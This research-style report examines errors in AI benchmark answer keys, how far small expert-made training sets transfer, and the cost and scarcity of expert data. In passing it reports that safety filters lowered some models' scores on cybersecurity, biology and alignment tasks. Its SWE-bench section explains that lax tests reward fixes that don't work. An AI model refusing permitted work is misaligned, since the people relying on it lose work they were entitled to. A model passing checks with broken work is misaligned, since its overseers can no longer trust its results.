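On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from behind Gemini to ahead of it, so errors in the answer key can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. But models also helped find errors and suggest corrections, so the new answers may favour those that models tend to give, which would exaggerate the improvement.

### FrontierMath

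Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to review them before it released a corrected version.

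That version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The share was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in Tier 4, the research-level set. The harder problems therefore didn't have a higher rate of known errors, though their errors may be harder to find. Some of the changes were to the problem statements, so 42% isn't the share of problems with a wrong final answer.

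An answer key makes a problem easy to check, as Wei says, but checking the key itself can take as long as solving the problem.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Most software tests in these benchmarks come from programmers who wrote them for their own projects, so the experts mainly decided which tests were suitable for judging AI. SWE-bench takes reported problems from 12 open-source projects and pairs each with the tests that came with its original fix. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to screen 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each. The 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified.

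OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model can fix the problem correctly and still fail because it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

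The 59.4% figure is much higher than it would be for a random sample, because a model is more likely to fail a problem if its tests are faulty. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. That is a minimum, because some of those problems may be faulty too. A model can pass a faulty problem if the tests are too lax, or if it has memorized the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible.

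OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these in more detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the AI's analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This could be too low, because the detailed review didn't cover the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

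The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives a lower figure, based on its author's audit of the whole set. It estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow. The figures differ partly because OpenAI also counted tests that accept incomplete fixes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often. Without those tasks, their total would be about 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

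Models can pass some broken tasks. Leading models pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task.

Such passes could do more harm in training than failures. If a test is so strict that every attempt fails, the developer mainly wastes compute. But if a model sometimes guesses the name a test requires, it learns to guess what the original programmer did. A lax test rewards fixes that don't fully work. In the experiments with faulty arithmetic graders, accepting wrong answers did much more damage than rejecting correct ones.

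### When experts disagree

An error rate is harder to define when a question has no single right answer. Phan and colleagues, citing the research behind the medical benchmark HealthBench, note that physicians frequently disagree about complex health topics. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. A reviewer's judgment of a business report, for example, may depend on whether she prefers brevity or detail.

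Agreement between experts can still give a rough idea of how reliable they are. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions that do have a right answer. If each is right with probability a and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two experts agree 80% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time, but would take three times as many expert hours.

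A vote among experts can't remove mistakes they share. Three engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but many faults remained. If experts disagree because they have different preferences, a vote only identifies the more popular one. A developer who uses the result as an answer key will train the model to treat that preference as a fact.

### Quality control in training data

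Companies that make training tasks describe some of the same problems. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easier to hire than to manage and worried that contractors were using language models to do the work. When a contractor submits a model's answer as her own, the developer pays an expert's rate for synthetic data and may train on the model's mistakes.

Impossible tasks can also get through. A task that a model fails every time may be very hard, or it may have a wrong answer key or missing information. One founder told Barber and Denain that the way to rule out such errors is a blind solve, in which another person completes the task independently. This is a stronger check than reading the author's solution, because a reader can follow a persuasive argument to the wrong answer. But a blind solve of a problem like those in FrontierMath could take another expert hours or days.

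Some faults come from the software around a task, which can make the task impossible to complete even when the expert's answer key is correct. A lab researcher complained that many simulated websites are useless because people generate them with AI and leave them full of bugs.

Working conditions may add to the errors. A communications expert told Bianet that her client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The rubrics kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. This is one person's account of one project, but such rules would discourage anyone from spending an extra half-hour on a doubtful answer. HLE's reviewers also had little time. In both cases, a developer might get better data from the same experts by paying for more time per task.

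### Who should check whom

AI systems helped find many of the errors in these benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers agreed that 249 (87%) of the 286 tasks flagged by the automatic filter were broken. Experts had already vetted FrontierMath when the AI-assisted review flagged a third of its problems. We can't tell how many of these errors people would have found without AI, because the audits combined human and AI work.

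A model's confidence may also help locate errors. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, which is roughly the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points after the corrections. This suggests that the model had often given high confidence to answers that were marked wrong because the question or key was faulty. When a strong model gives a different answer from the key with high confidence, an expert should probably recheck the key.

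Developers could therefore have models attempt every task, then ask experts to review only those where a model's answer conflicts with the answer key. This would take much less expert time than rechecking every task. The experts would still make the final decision, since they may know something the model doesn't.

However, this method misses an error when the model makes the same mistake as the expert, or when a lax test accepts a faulty solution. The agents in the SWE-bench Pro audit flagged lax tests in only 4.1% of the tasks, less than half the engineers' 9.4%. So they were least reliable at finding the faults most likely to reward bad work. To catch more of these, engineers would also need to review a sample of the tasks that models pass.

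## How far expert data improves a model beyond the tasks it covers

If reliable tasks take experts this long to write and check, it matters how many a model needs. That depends on transfer, or improvement on tasks outside the training set. For example, a developer might want a model to do the work of the 180 occupations that Mercor's benchmark map lists in computing, law, business and healthcare. If 1,000 expert-made tasks were enough for one occupation, and the skill carried over to every other occupation in the same field, the developer would need 4,000 tasks, 1,000 for each field. If nothing carried over, it would need 180,000, and expert time could easily become the limiting input.

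Researchers have measured transfer to new questions in the same subject, to harder questions, and to other subjects. The results are quite different.

### Training on a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Meta model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the rest from an existing dataset. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%.

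In the LIMA paper, Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They rated 20 answers to prompts unlike any in the training set, and judged 45% excellent and 20% failures. In a random sample of 50 answers, 50% were excellent and 12% were failures. The paper also relied on crowd workers' preferences, which don't establish that an answer is correct, so it is better evidence about form than about accuracy.

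Two papers describe similar work in mathematics, where accuracy is easy to measure. Both teams fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, dropped any that either of two Qwen models could solve, and chose 1,000 of the rest from 50 subject areas. Google's Gemini wrote the worked solutions. For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose 817 difficult problems from a pool of tens of millions. They gathered solutions written by people and by models, and kept those that explained the crucial steps and checked the results.

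| Benchmark | Before s1 training | After s1 training | Before LIMO training | After LIMO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The s1 model reached 56.7% on AIME with a method called budget forcing. When the model tried to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This often led it to correct a mistake.

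These are large gains from very little data, but their exact size is uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers. The two papers also give the same starting model different scores on the same exam. Ye and colleagues claim an improvement of 40.5 points across ten benchmarks, but they compare LIMO with a version of the model that had become worse after training on 100,000 other examples. Compared with the original model, the gain is 22.9 points.

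The choice of examples made a big difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead chose 1,000 questions at random, by length or by diversity alone, the resulting models scored about 30 points lower on AIME on average. Using all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the original 1,000. *LIMR* (2025) reports a similar result for RL, with 1,389 automatically selected mathematics problems working at least as well as the full set of 8,523.

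More data can still help. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples generated mostly by R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

Neither project needed much new expert work. Most of the questions came from existing exams, competitions and datasets, including 182 from Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset correct, but the researchers kept the others because they wanted to teach the model a way of reasoning.

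### Whether examples teach a skill or draw one out

A model that can learn from so many wrong solutions probably isn't learning much mathematics from them. Ye and colleagues think the model already has the knowledge and the examples show it how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1, describing the ability to reason as latent in the pre-trained weights.

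To test this explanation, Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model with the same design and number of weights on the same 817 examples. Its pre-training data had included less high-quality mathematics and code, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. Ye and colleagues say that Meta used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone in pre-training Llama 3, about twice as many as it used for all of Llama 2's pre-training.

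The difference may also arise because the newer model had better fine-tuning before the experiment began, or because it had seen some of the test problems. Wu and colleagues found strong signs that a related Qwen model had memorised much of MATH-500. But memorisation is less likely to explain LIMO's gain from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from China's 2024 high school mathematics league. Ye and colleagues chose recent exams to reduce this risk, and their training set contained no problems in Chinese.

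The examples seem to have taught the model habits as well as drawing out its knowledge. After training, it wrote longer solutions, and it questioned its own statements and checked its calculations much more often than before. These habits are useful in many problems, which helps explain why a small training set can have a broad effect.

A few hundred good examples may therefore be enough for professional work when pre-training already covers the subject, but they can't draw out knowledge that the model never acquired. Chiao's unrecorded sense that something is wrong with a patient may be an example of such knowledge, and we can infer very little from 817 mathematics problems about how much data it would take to teach it.

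### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could also save expert time by training on easy questions and relying on the model to apply what it learns to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works with the supervision gap recovered:

SGR = (score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

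If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no examples, 58% after easy examples and 60% after hard ones, the SGR is 0.8. The ratio doesn't measure the size of the gain. Scores of 50%, 51% and 51% would give a perfect SGR of 1, even though neither kind of example helped much.

The researchers tested Meta's Llama-2-70B on school and college science, trivia and mathematics word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. In their main experiment, they put eight or ten example questions in the prompt, and the SGR was usually between 0.7 and 1. For college science and mathematics, high school examples worked as well as college ones. The SGR fell to 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade examples.

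Easy examples can even be the better choice when hard ones cost more or contain more mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one. On the same budget, training on easy questions usually produced better scores on hard ones. In another test, they deliberately mislabeled some questions and found that easy questions with 10% errors were more useful than hard questions with 20%. As the previous section showed, such error rates are realistic for difficult benchmarks.

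Hase and colleagues hope that models could learn subjects such as medicine and law without much expert time. They think easy examples draw out knowledge from pre-training, and don't claim that the examples teach entirely new skills. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions before. They also needed questions that people can answer reliably, so the results may not apply to work at the limits of expert knowledge.

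#### Later tests with reasoning problems

RL on easy problems has worked less well for problems that require many steps. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on mathematics problems at the two lowest of five levels of complexity. The models improved at the third level, but the gains levelled off as the problems became more complex. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on the hardest problems could also solve easier ones, while models trained on easier problems failed to progress to harder ones. Ye and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on 500 past AIME problems scored about 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on 500 simple problems.

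Training only on hard problems doesn't work if the model can't make any progress on them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) combines a mathematical proof with small experiments. Models failed when they trained only on hard problems or only on very simple ones. Those trained on a mixture that included simple problems could solve problems more complex than any in the training set.

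*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) suggests why. It examined which patterns inside models RL strengthens. Training on problems that the model could sometimes solve strengthened useful reasoning, while training on very hard ones mostly strengthened filler, so the model wrote longer text that looked like reasoning but contributed little to the calculation. This fits the preference of Barber and Denain's interviewees for tasks that a model can solve at least occasionally.

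Developers may be able to make a hard task easier instead of asking an expert for a new one. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turned problems that a model couldn't solve into multiple-choice or fill-in-the-gap questions, and trained the model on its successful attempts. The model then solved up to 18.9% of the original problems. But it had trained on the same problems with the correct answers, so it may have memorized some of the answers. On MATH-500, which it hadn't trained on, it largely maintained its performance rather than improving.

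A model can also get better at harder versions of a task without getting better at the same task in another form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that nearly all the methods used to train Qwen models on simpler problems improved the models' results on harder ones. But the models barely improved, and sometimes got worse, when the same procedure appeared in a different form, such as code instead of ordinary language. This is worrying for professional work, where the same calculation might appear in an email, a spreadsheet or a contract.

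Hase and colleagues may have found better transfer than the RL studies did because many of their hard questions mainly required more knowledge, which the model already had, while the RL studies used problems that required longer or more complicated reasoning. Hase and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, since transfer was weaker when they fine-tuned the model on word problems that take several steps. If the explanation is right, experts could write easier tasks to help a model use facts it knows, but would still need to write some hard ones to teach it to do long pieces of work.

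### Training on rubrics

Most of these experiments used questions with a fixed answer. Researchers can use rubrics to test transfer in more open-ended work, but the published trials are narrower than ideal.

*Rubrics as Rewards* shows how criteria for training can come from a question and a reference answer. A model reads both and writes criteria in four categories:

- essential facts or safety checks
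- important reasoning
- optional matters of style or extra depth
- pitfalls, meaning common mistakes

It is instructed to treat the reference answer as guidance, because even an ideal answer may leave something out. Expert knowledge can therefore enter mainly through the reference answer.

Some of these criteria are more likely than others to help with other tasks. A criterion requiring the reasoning before the conclusion could improve a model's answers to almost any question, while one requiring the correct dose of a particular drug is useful for hardly any other question. The number of rubrics is therefore a poor predictor of how widely a model will improve.

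In the heart-question trial by Ahmadi and colleagues, the model's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on HealthBench conversations, which came from a different source than its training questions. This shows some transfer to new questions, but both the training questions and the test were about the heart.

In *ClinAlign*, the general principles that matched doctors' edited rubrics also applied to many medical questions. That test was medical too, so it doesn't show whether the model would get better at non-medical work, such as reviewing a contract.

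*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study that used automatically verifiable rewards for problems with a fixed answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either kind of reward alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. This penalty might improve transfer, because faulty reasoning that happens to give the right answer to one problem will probably fail on the next.

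### Uneven data and uneven ability

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, the machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra writes that there are "no notable signs of generalization", and that models do well on tasks they train on but are fragile on new ones. Where a model is weak, he looks for a gap in its data. DePue makes a similar claim about lagging professions, but von Werra's is a broader claim about how models learn.

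His main example is programming. He thinks models became good at it because the data are plentiful, not because the problems are well structured. Public code sites hold 28 million projects, and their histories record how people changed the code and what they said about it. In mathematics, developers searched the web for university exercises and other good sources, and added synthetic data. Alibaba collected up to a trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-Math. Science is harder because a published paper leaves out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to it.

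If von Werra is right that nothing generalises, training on mathematics and code should not help with other work. Several studies have tested this, with mixed results.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models before and after further training on mathematics, code or both. On average, the models improved by 11.08% in mathematics and 5.82% in code, but got 0.27% worse at knowledge-intensive work. Models trained on code alone improved by 15.44% in mathematics, which is clear evidence of transfer from code to mathematics. These figures come from existing models that differ in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the training data. That may be why models trained on mathematics alone improved by only 2.18% in mathematics, less than those trained on code.

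Transfer was better in the other direction, with training on knowledge-intensive reasoning also helping with mathematics and code. Perhaps legal and medical questions give a model practice in careful reasoning that it can use in mathematics, while mathematics problems don't teach it law or medicine. If so, expert tasks may help beyond their own subjects, and cheap mathematics problems are a poor substitute for them.

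Other studies also found that training on mathematics helps with only some other subjects. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems at every level of difficulty, but barely helped with code or science questions. Larger models became worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on mathematics damaged other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the gains outside mathematics were limited.

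Mathematics seems to benefit from almost any training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model improved at mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Science improved somewhat with training in other subjects, while logic and puzzles hardly improved without data of their own. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that mathematics, code and science gained the most from training on other subjects. It attributes this to pre-training, which covers these three subjects better than logic, simulation or working with tables. Even in mathematics and code, scores rose much less on the harder benchmarks.

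Training can also improve a model on a subject that the data doesn't cover. LIMO's mathematics problems raised the model's score on graduate-level science questions by nearly 19 points. However, a dataset of 114,000 examples that included science lowered the same model's science score from 48.0% to 42.9%. A model's improvement therefore depends on the quality of the examples and how it trains on them, as well as on their subject.

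So von Werra goes too far when he says there are no notable signs of generalisation, but much of the evidence supports a weaker version of his claim. Training in one subject seems to help most with other subjects the model already knows well from pre-training, so even transfer depends on earlier data. Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized models and trained them on one or a few subjects. The leading AI companies train much larger models on many subjects at once, which could lead to better transfer.

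Von Werra's essay also supports the case for experts less than its emphasis on data suggests. He wants to record experiments as scientists carry them out, build simulations, and have models generate data that a program can verify. He adds that once one model has a skill, others can learn it cheaply by training on its output. Experts might then be needed only to teach a skill to the first model.

### Progress in professional work

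OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that can be used to follow models' progress across those occupations. The tasks call for products such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience helped design them. Expert judges compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

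Models improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o won or drew 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5, released about 15 months later, reached 38.8%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47%, as CoinGeek reported in September 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvement of leading models as roughly linear. OpenAI later said GPT-5.2 could outperform professionals on well-specified tasks, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'*.

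Results from 2026 mostly use different scales. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rates models on the GDPval tasks by comparing them with one another, much as chess ratings compare players. Its highest rating in April 2026 was 1777, for GPT-5.5. By June it was 1890, for Claude Opus 4.8. On the usual chess scale, a 113-point lead means winning about 66% of the time. This shows further progress, but the ratings don't measure how often either model would beat a professional.

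The most recent result comes from GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). We can't add this gain to the 2025 figures because the tasks are different.

#### Longer assignments

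Models do much worse on another recent test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. It covers eleven fields and normally gives a model up to eight hours for a task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first but completed only 12% of the work. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).

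GDPval gives the model everything it needs for a task, while GDPx requires it to find the relevant information itself. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model must search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company purchase. Producing a good report from a clear brief evidently doesn't mean a model can also do the search.

However, GDPval measures whether a model's work is as good as a person's, while GDPx measures whether the model completes the task successfully. A model that scored zero in law may therefore still have produced some useful legal work. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit if the test shows that models need more of it.

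#### How much of the progress comes from expert data

GDPval can't measure how much of the improvement comes from expert data, because AI companies change several things between models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes its latest generation to work "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." A model can also score higher without new training. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance improved when they let a model reason for longer, gave it more context, or used better software around it.

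AI companies also disclose little about which expert tasks they buy. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in nearly all the sectors tested, and did particularly well in retail, wholesale and government. The model's skills may have carried over from other work, or Anthropic may have trained it on tasks from these sectors. We can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

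It may not be possible to divide the credit neatly between expert data and pre-training. After training on the same 817 LIMO examples, one Qwen model scored 10.0% on AIME and a newer one scored 57.1%. If a company reused its old expert tasks on a better pre-trained model, the score could rise sharply without any new expert work. The expert tasks would still contribute to the score, but the increase would come from pre-training.

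## What spending and prices show about scarcity

AI companies seldom reveal how much expert data improves their models, but some of the prices they pay for it have become public. People who cite these prices often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that expert data is expensive, that it is scarce, and that it limits what models can do.

- To show that expert data is expensive, it is enough to compare its price with the price of something else a developer could buy.
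- To show that it is in short supply, we need signs that developers can't get as much as they want at the current price, such as orders that suppliers can't fill or rising pay for the same work.
- To show that it limits capability, we need evidence that an extra dollar spent on it would improve a model more than an extra dollar spent on compute or other data.

One claim can be true without the others. Diamonds are expensive, but anyone with the money can buy one today, while a car factory may have to stop production because it can't get a one-dollar chip.

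### What experts and their tasks cost

Mercor pays its experts an average of $111 an hour, according to company figures in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. It advertises $110 to $250 for doctors, $60 to $180 for finance experts and $60 to $150 for lawyers. AI trainers in general earn about $31, according to Mercor's summary of data from job sites, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that one company promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

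Expert work therefore costs more than ordinary labelling, but doctors and lawyers are expensive in any job. One physician who works for Mercor said his hourly rate there matches his pay as a doctor. That is only one case, but a severe shortage would normally push pay for training AI above what the same people earn elsewhere.

Several interviewees told Barber and Denain that an RL task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. At $111 an hour, $200 would buy less than two hours of an expert's time and $2,000 about 18 hours, even if the supplier kept nothing. That is enough time for a careful medical question with a rubric, but not for a problem that takes one mathematician days to solve and another days to check.

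The simulated software costs extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. If a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Much of that pays for engineering rather than professional knowledge.

Two founders also told Barber and Denain that a task costs four to five times as much if the supplier agrees to sell it to only one customer. The expert does the same work either way, so a high price can reflect a developer's wish to keep a task from its competitors and doesn't by itself show that experts are scarce.

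### Zhu and Kang's comparison with compute

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compare the cost of labelling data with the cost of compute. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of data companies such as Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They then added up the reported compute costs of training six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. Their result is

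data companies' revenue / compute for the six final training runs ≈ 3.1

The two totals cover different work. The revenue came from all the companies' customers and projects, including other models and unsuccessful experiments. The compute total covers only the final training run of each of the six models, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. If AI developers used 3.1 times as much compute on all their training and experiments as on these six runs, the two costs would be equal. Developers can also reuse a dataset for later models, but every new run needs its own compute.

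Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor, whose annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. That $99 million rise is about a ninth of what Scale AI alone earned in 2024, so the factor of 88 can't be the growth of the whole market if Mercor explains most of it.

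They add two case studies, in which they assume that a person would charge $100 to label each example:

| Model | Examples | Assumed data cost | RL compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

Zhu and Kang correctly point out that data would still cost more than compute if their $100 assumption were ten times too high. The two would cost the same at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. A new question from a specialist costs far more, but developers often take questions and answers from exams, competitions and existing datasets, which can cost almost nothing. Like Kandpal and Raffel's valuation of scraped text, the $100 figure estimates what it would cost to have people make the data, not what the developer paid. The compute figures also leave out the pre-training that made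 the RL possible.

The estimate therefore supports the modest claim that expert-made examples can cost more than the RL run that uses them. Zhu and Kang also conclude that human data will become the bottleneck if these trends continue, but that doesn't follow from the data's cost, even if their ratio is right.

### What AI companies spend on data

Company-wide figures suggest that developers spend much more on compute than on data. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and possibly $19 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain also put its 2026 research compute at about $19 billion. DePue estimates that all outside data suppliers together take in about $7 billion a year. Their customers combined therefore spend about 37 cents on data for every dollar OpenAI planned to spend on this compute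 in 2026.

DePue's figure leaves out the data that AI companies make themselves, and other estimates are higher. The magazine feature *Feeding the machine* cites investors and industry insiders who put AI companies' spending on data at over $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies, though it says there are no good statistics. Even $10 billion would be about half of OpenAI's projected spending on compute.

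The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025. Research and development totals normally include researchers' pay, so we can't use this figure as a measure of spending on compute.

It is better to compare spending on data and compute within one company. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year after September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a year's compute would cost nearly $12 billion, about twelve times the reported figure for environments. But Anthropic may not have spent the full $1 billion, and it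 probably bought other kinds of expert data too.

OpenAI's own forecast for data is smaller still. Its internal documents put the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million for one year and predicted that it would fall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The $500 million is about 6% of the training budget for 2025 or 3% of the projection for 2026. DePue expects AI companies' total spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Both forecasts can be right only if other companies spend far more than OpenAI or OpenAI's forecast leaves out much of what DePue counts as data.

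### Whether experts are in short supply

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, Dagens PS reports. This is the most direct claim of a shortage, but it comes from a company that benefits if customers believe it. It is also unclear whether customers would pay for all that work at current prices.

Suppliers' sales show that demand is growing fast:

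| Supplier | Sales | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Press report on a financial document |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year, November 2026 | Company claim, from its latest month |
| Surge | Over $1 billion | Press report, period not stated |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million a year, September 2026 | Company claim, from its recent pace |

Mercor's figure for November comes from NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, which quotes Foody. Mercor sold $250 million of work in its latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate. The total is gross, so it includes what Mercor pays its experts.

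Investors expect this growth to continue. Mercor's valuation doubled to $20 billion in about a year, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, and Forbes puts Surge's at about $24 billion. These valuations reflect expected profits, which a company can make either by supplying scarce workers or by organising plentiful ones well.

The number of hours experts work has probably grown fast too. In February 2026, Gold reported that Mercor paid its experts more than $1 million a day. By August, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Unless hourly pay rose several times over, which nobody has reported, most of the increase came from extra hours. Mercor evidently found people to work them within six months, so the supply of expert labour in general must be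 able to grow.

These figures also suggest that the average contractor does little work for Mercor. Four million dollars a day divided among 30,000 people is about $133 each, or 1.2 hours of work at $111 an hour. Many presumably have other jobs and might work longer if Mercor paid better or had more work that suited them.

The size of Mercor's network is harder to interpret. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) claims that it includes more than five million experts. Earlier in the year, he told Fast Company that it had over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists. The larger number may include everyone who has signed up, so it is weak evidence of how many people can write a good task.

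#### Who gets the money

Mercor's accounts show experts getting a smaller share of what customers pay, whereas we'd expect their share to grow if they were becoming scarcer. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share left after direct costs such as their pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for the experts.

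If a shortage of people were the main limit on Mercor's sales, the company could use some of this margin to offer higher pay. Its rising margin suggests it hasn't needed to, though there are other possible explanations. For example, Mercor has bought a company that builds RL environments, and selling more software could raise its margin even if each hour of expert work became more expensive.

Suppliers are also finding ways to use less expert time. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel's experts design scenarios, tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the quality checking. An investor in the company told Reuters that data is becoming harder to find. Snorkel's chief executive expects all useful data to need some human input for the foreseeable future, but also automated methods. If he is right, developers will still need experts, but expert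 hours won't have to grow as fast as the amount of data.

#### Scarcity at the top

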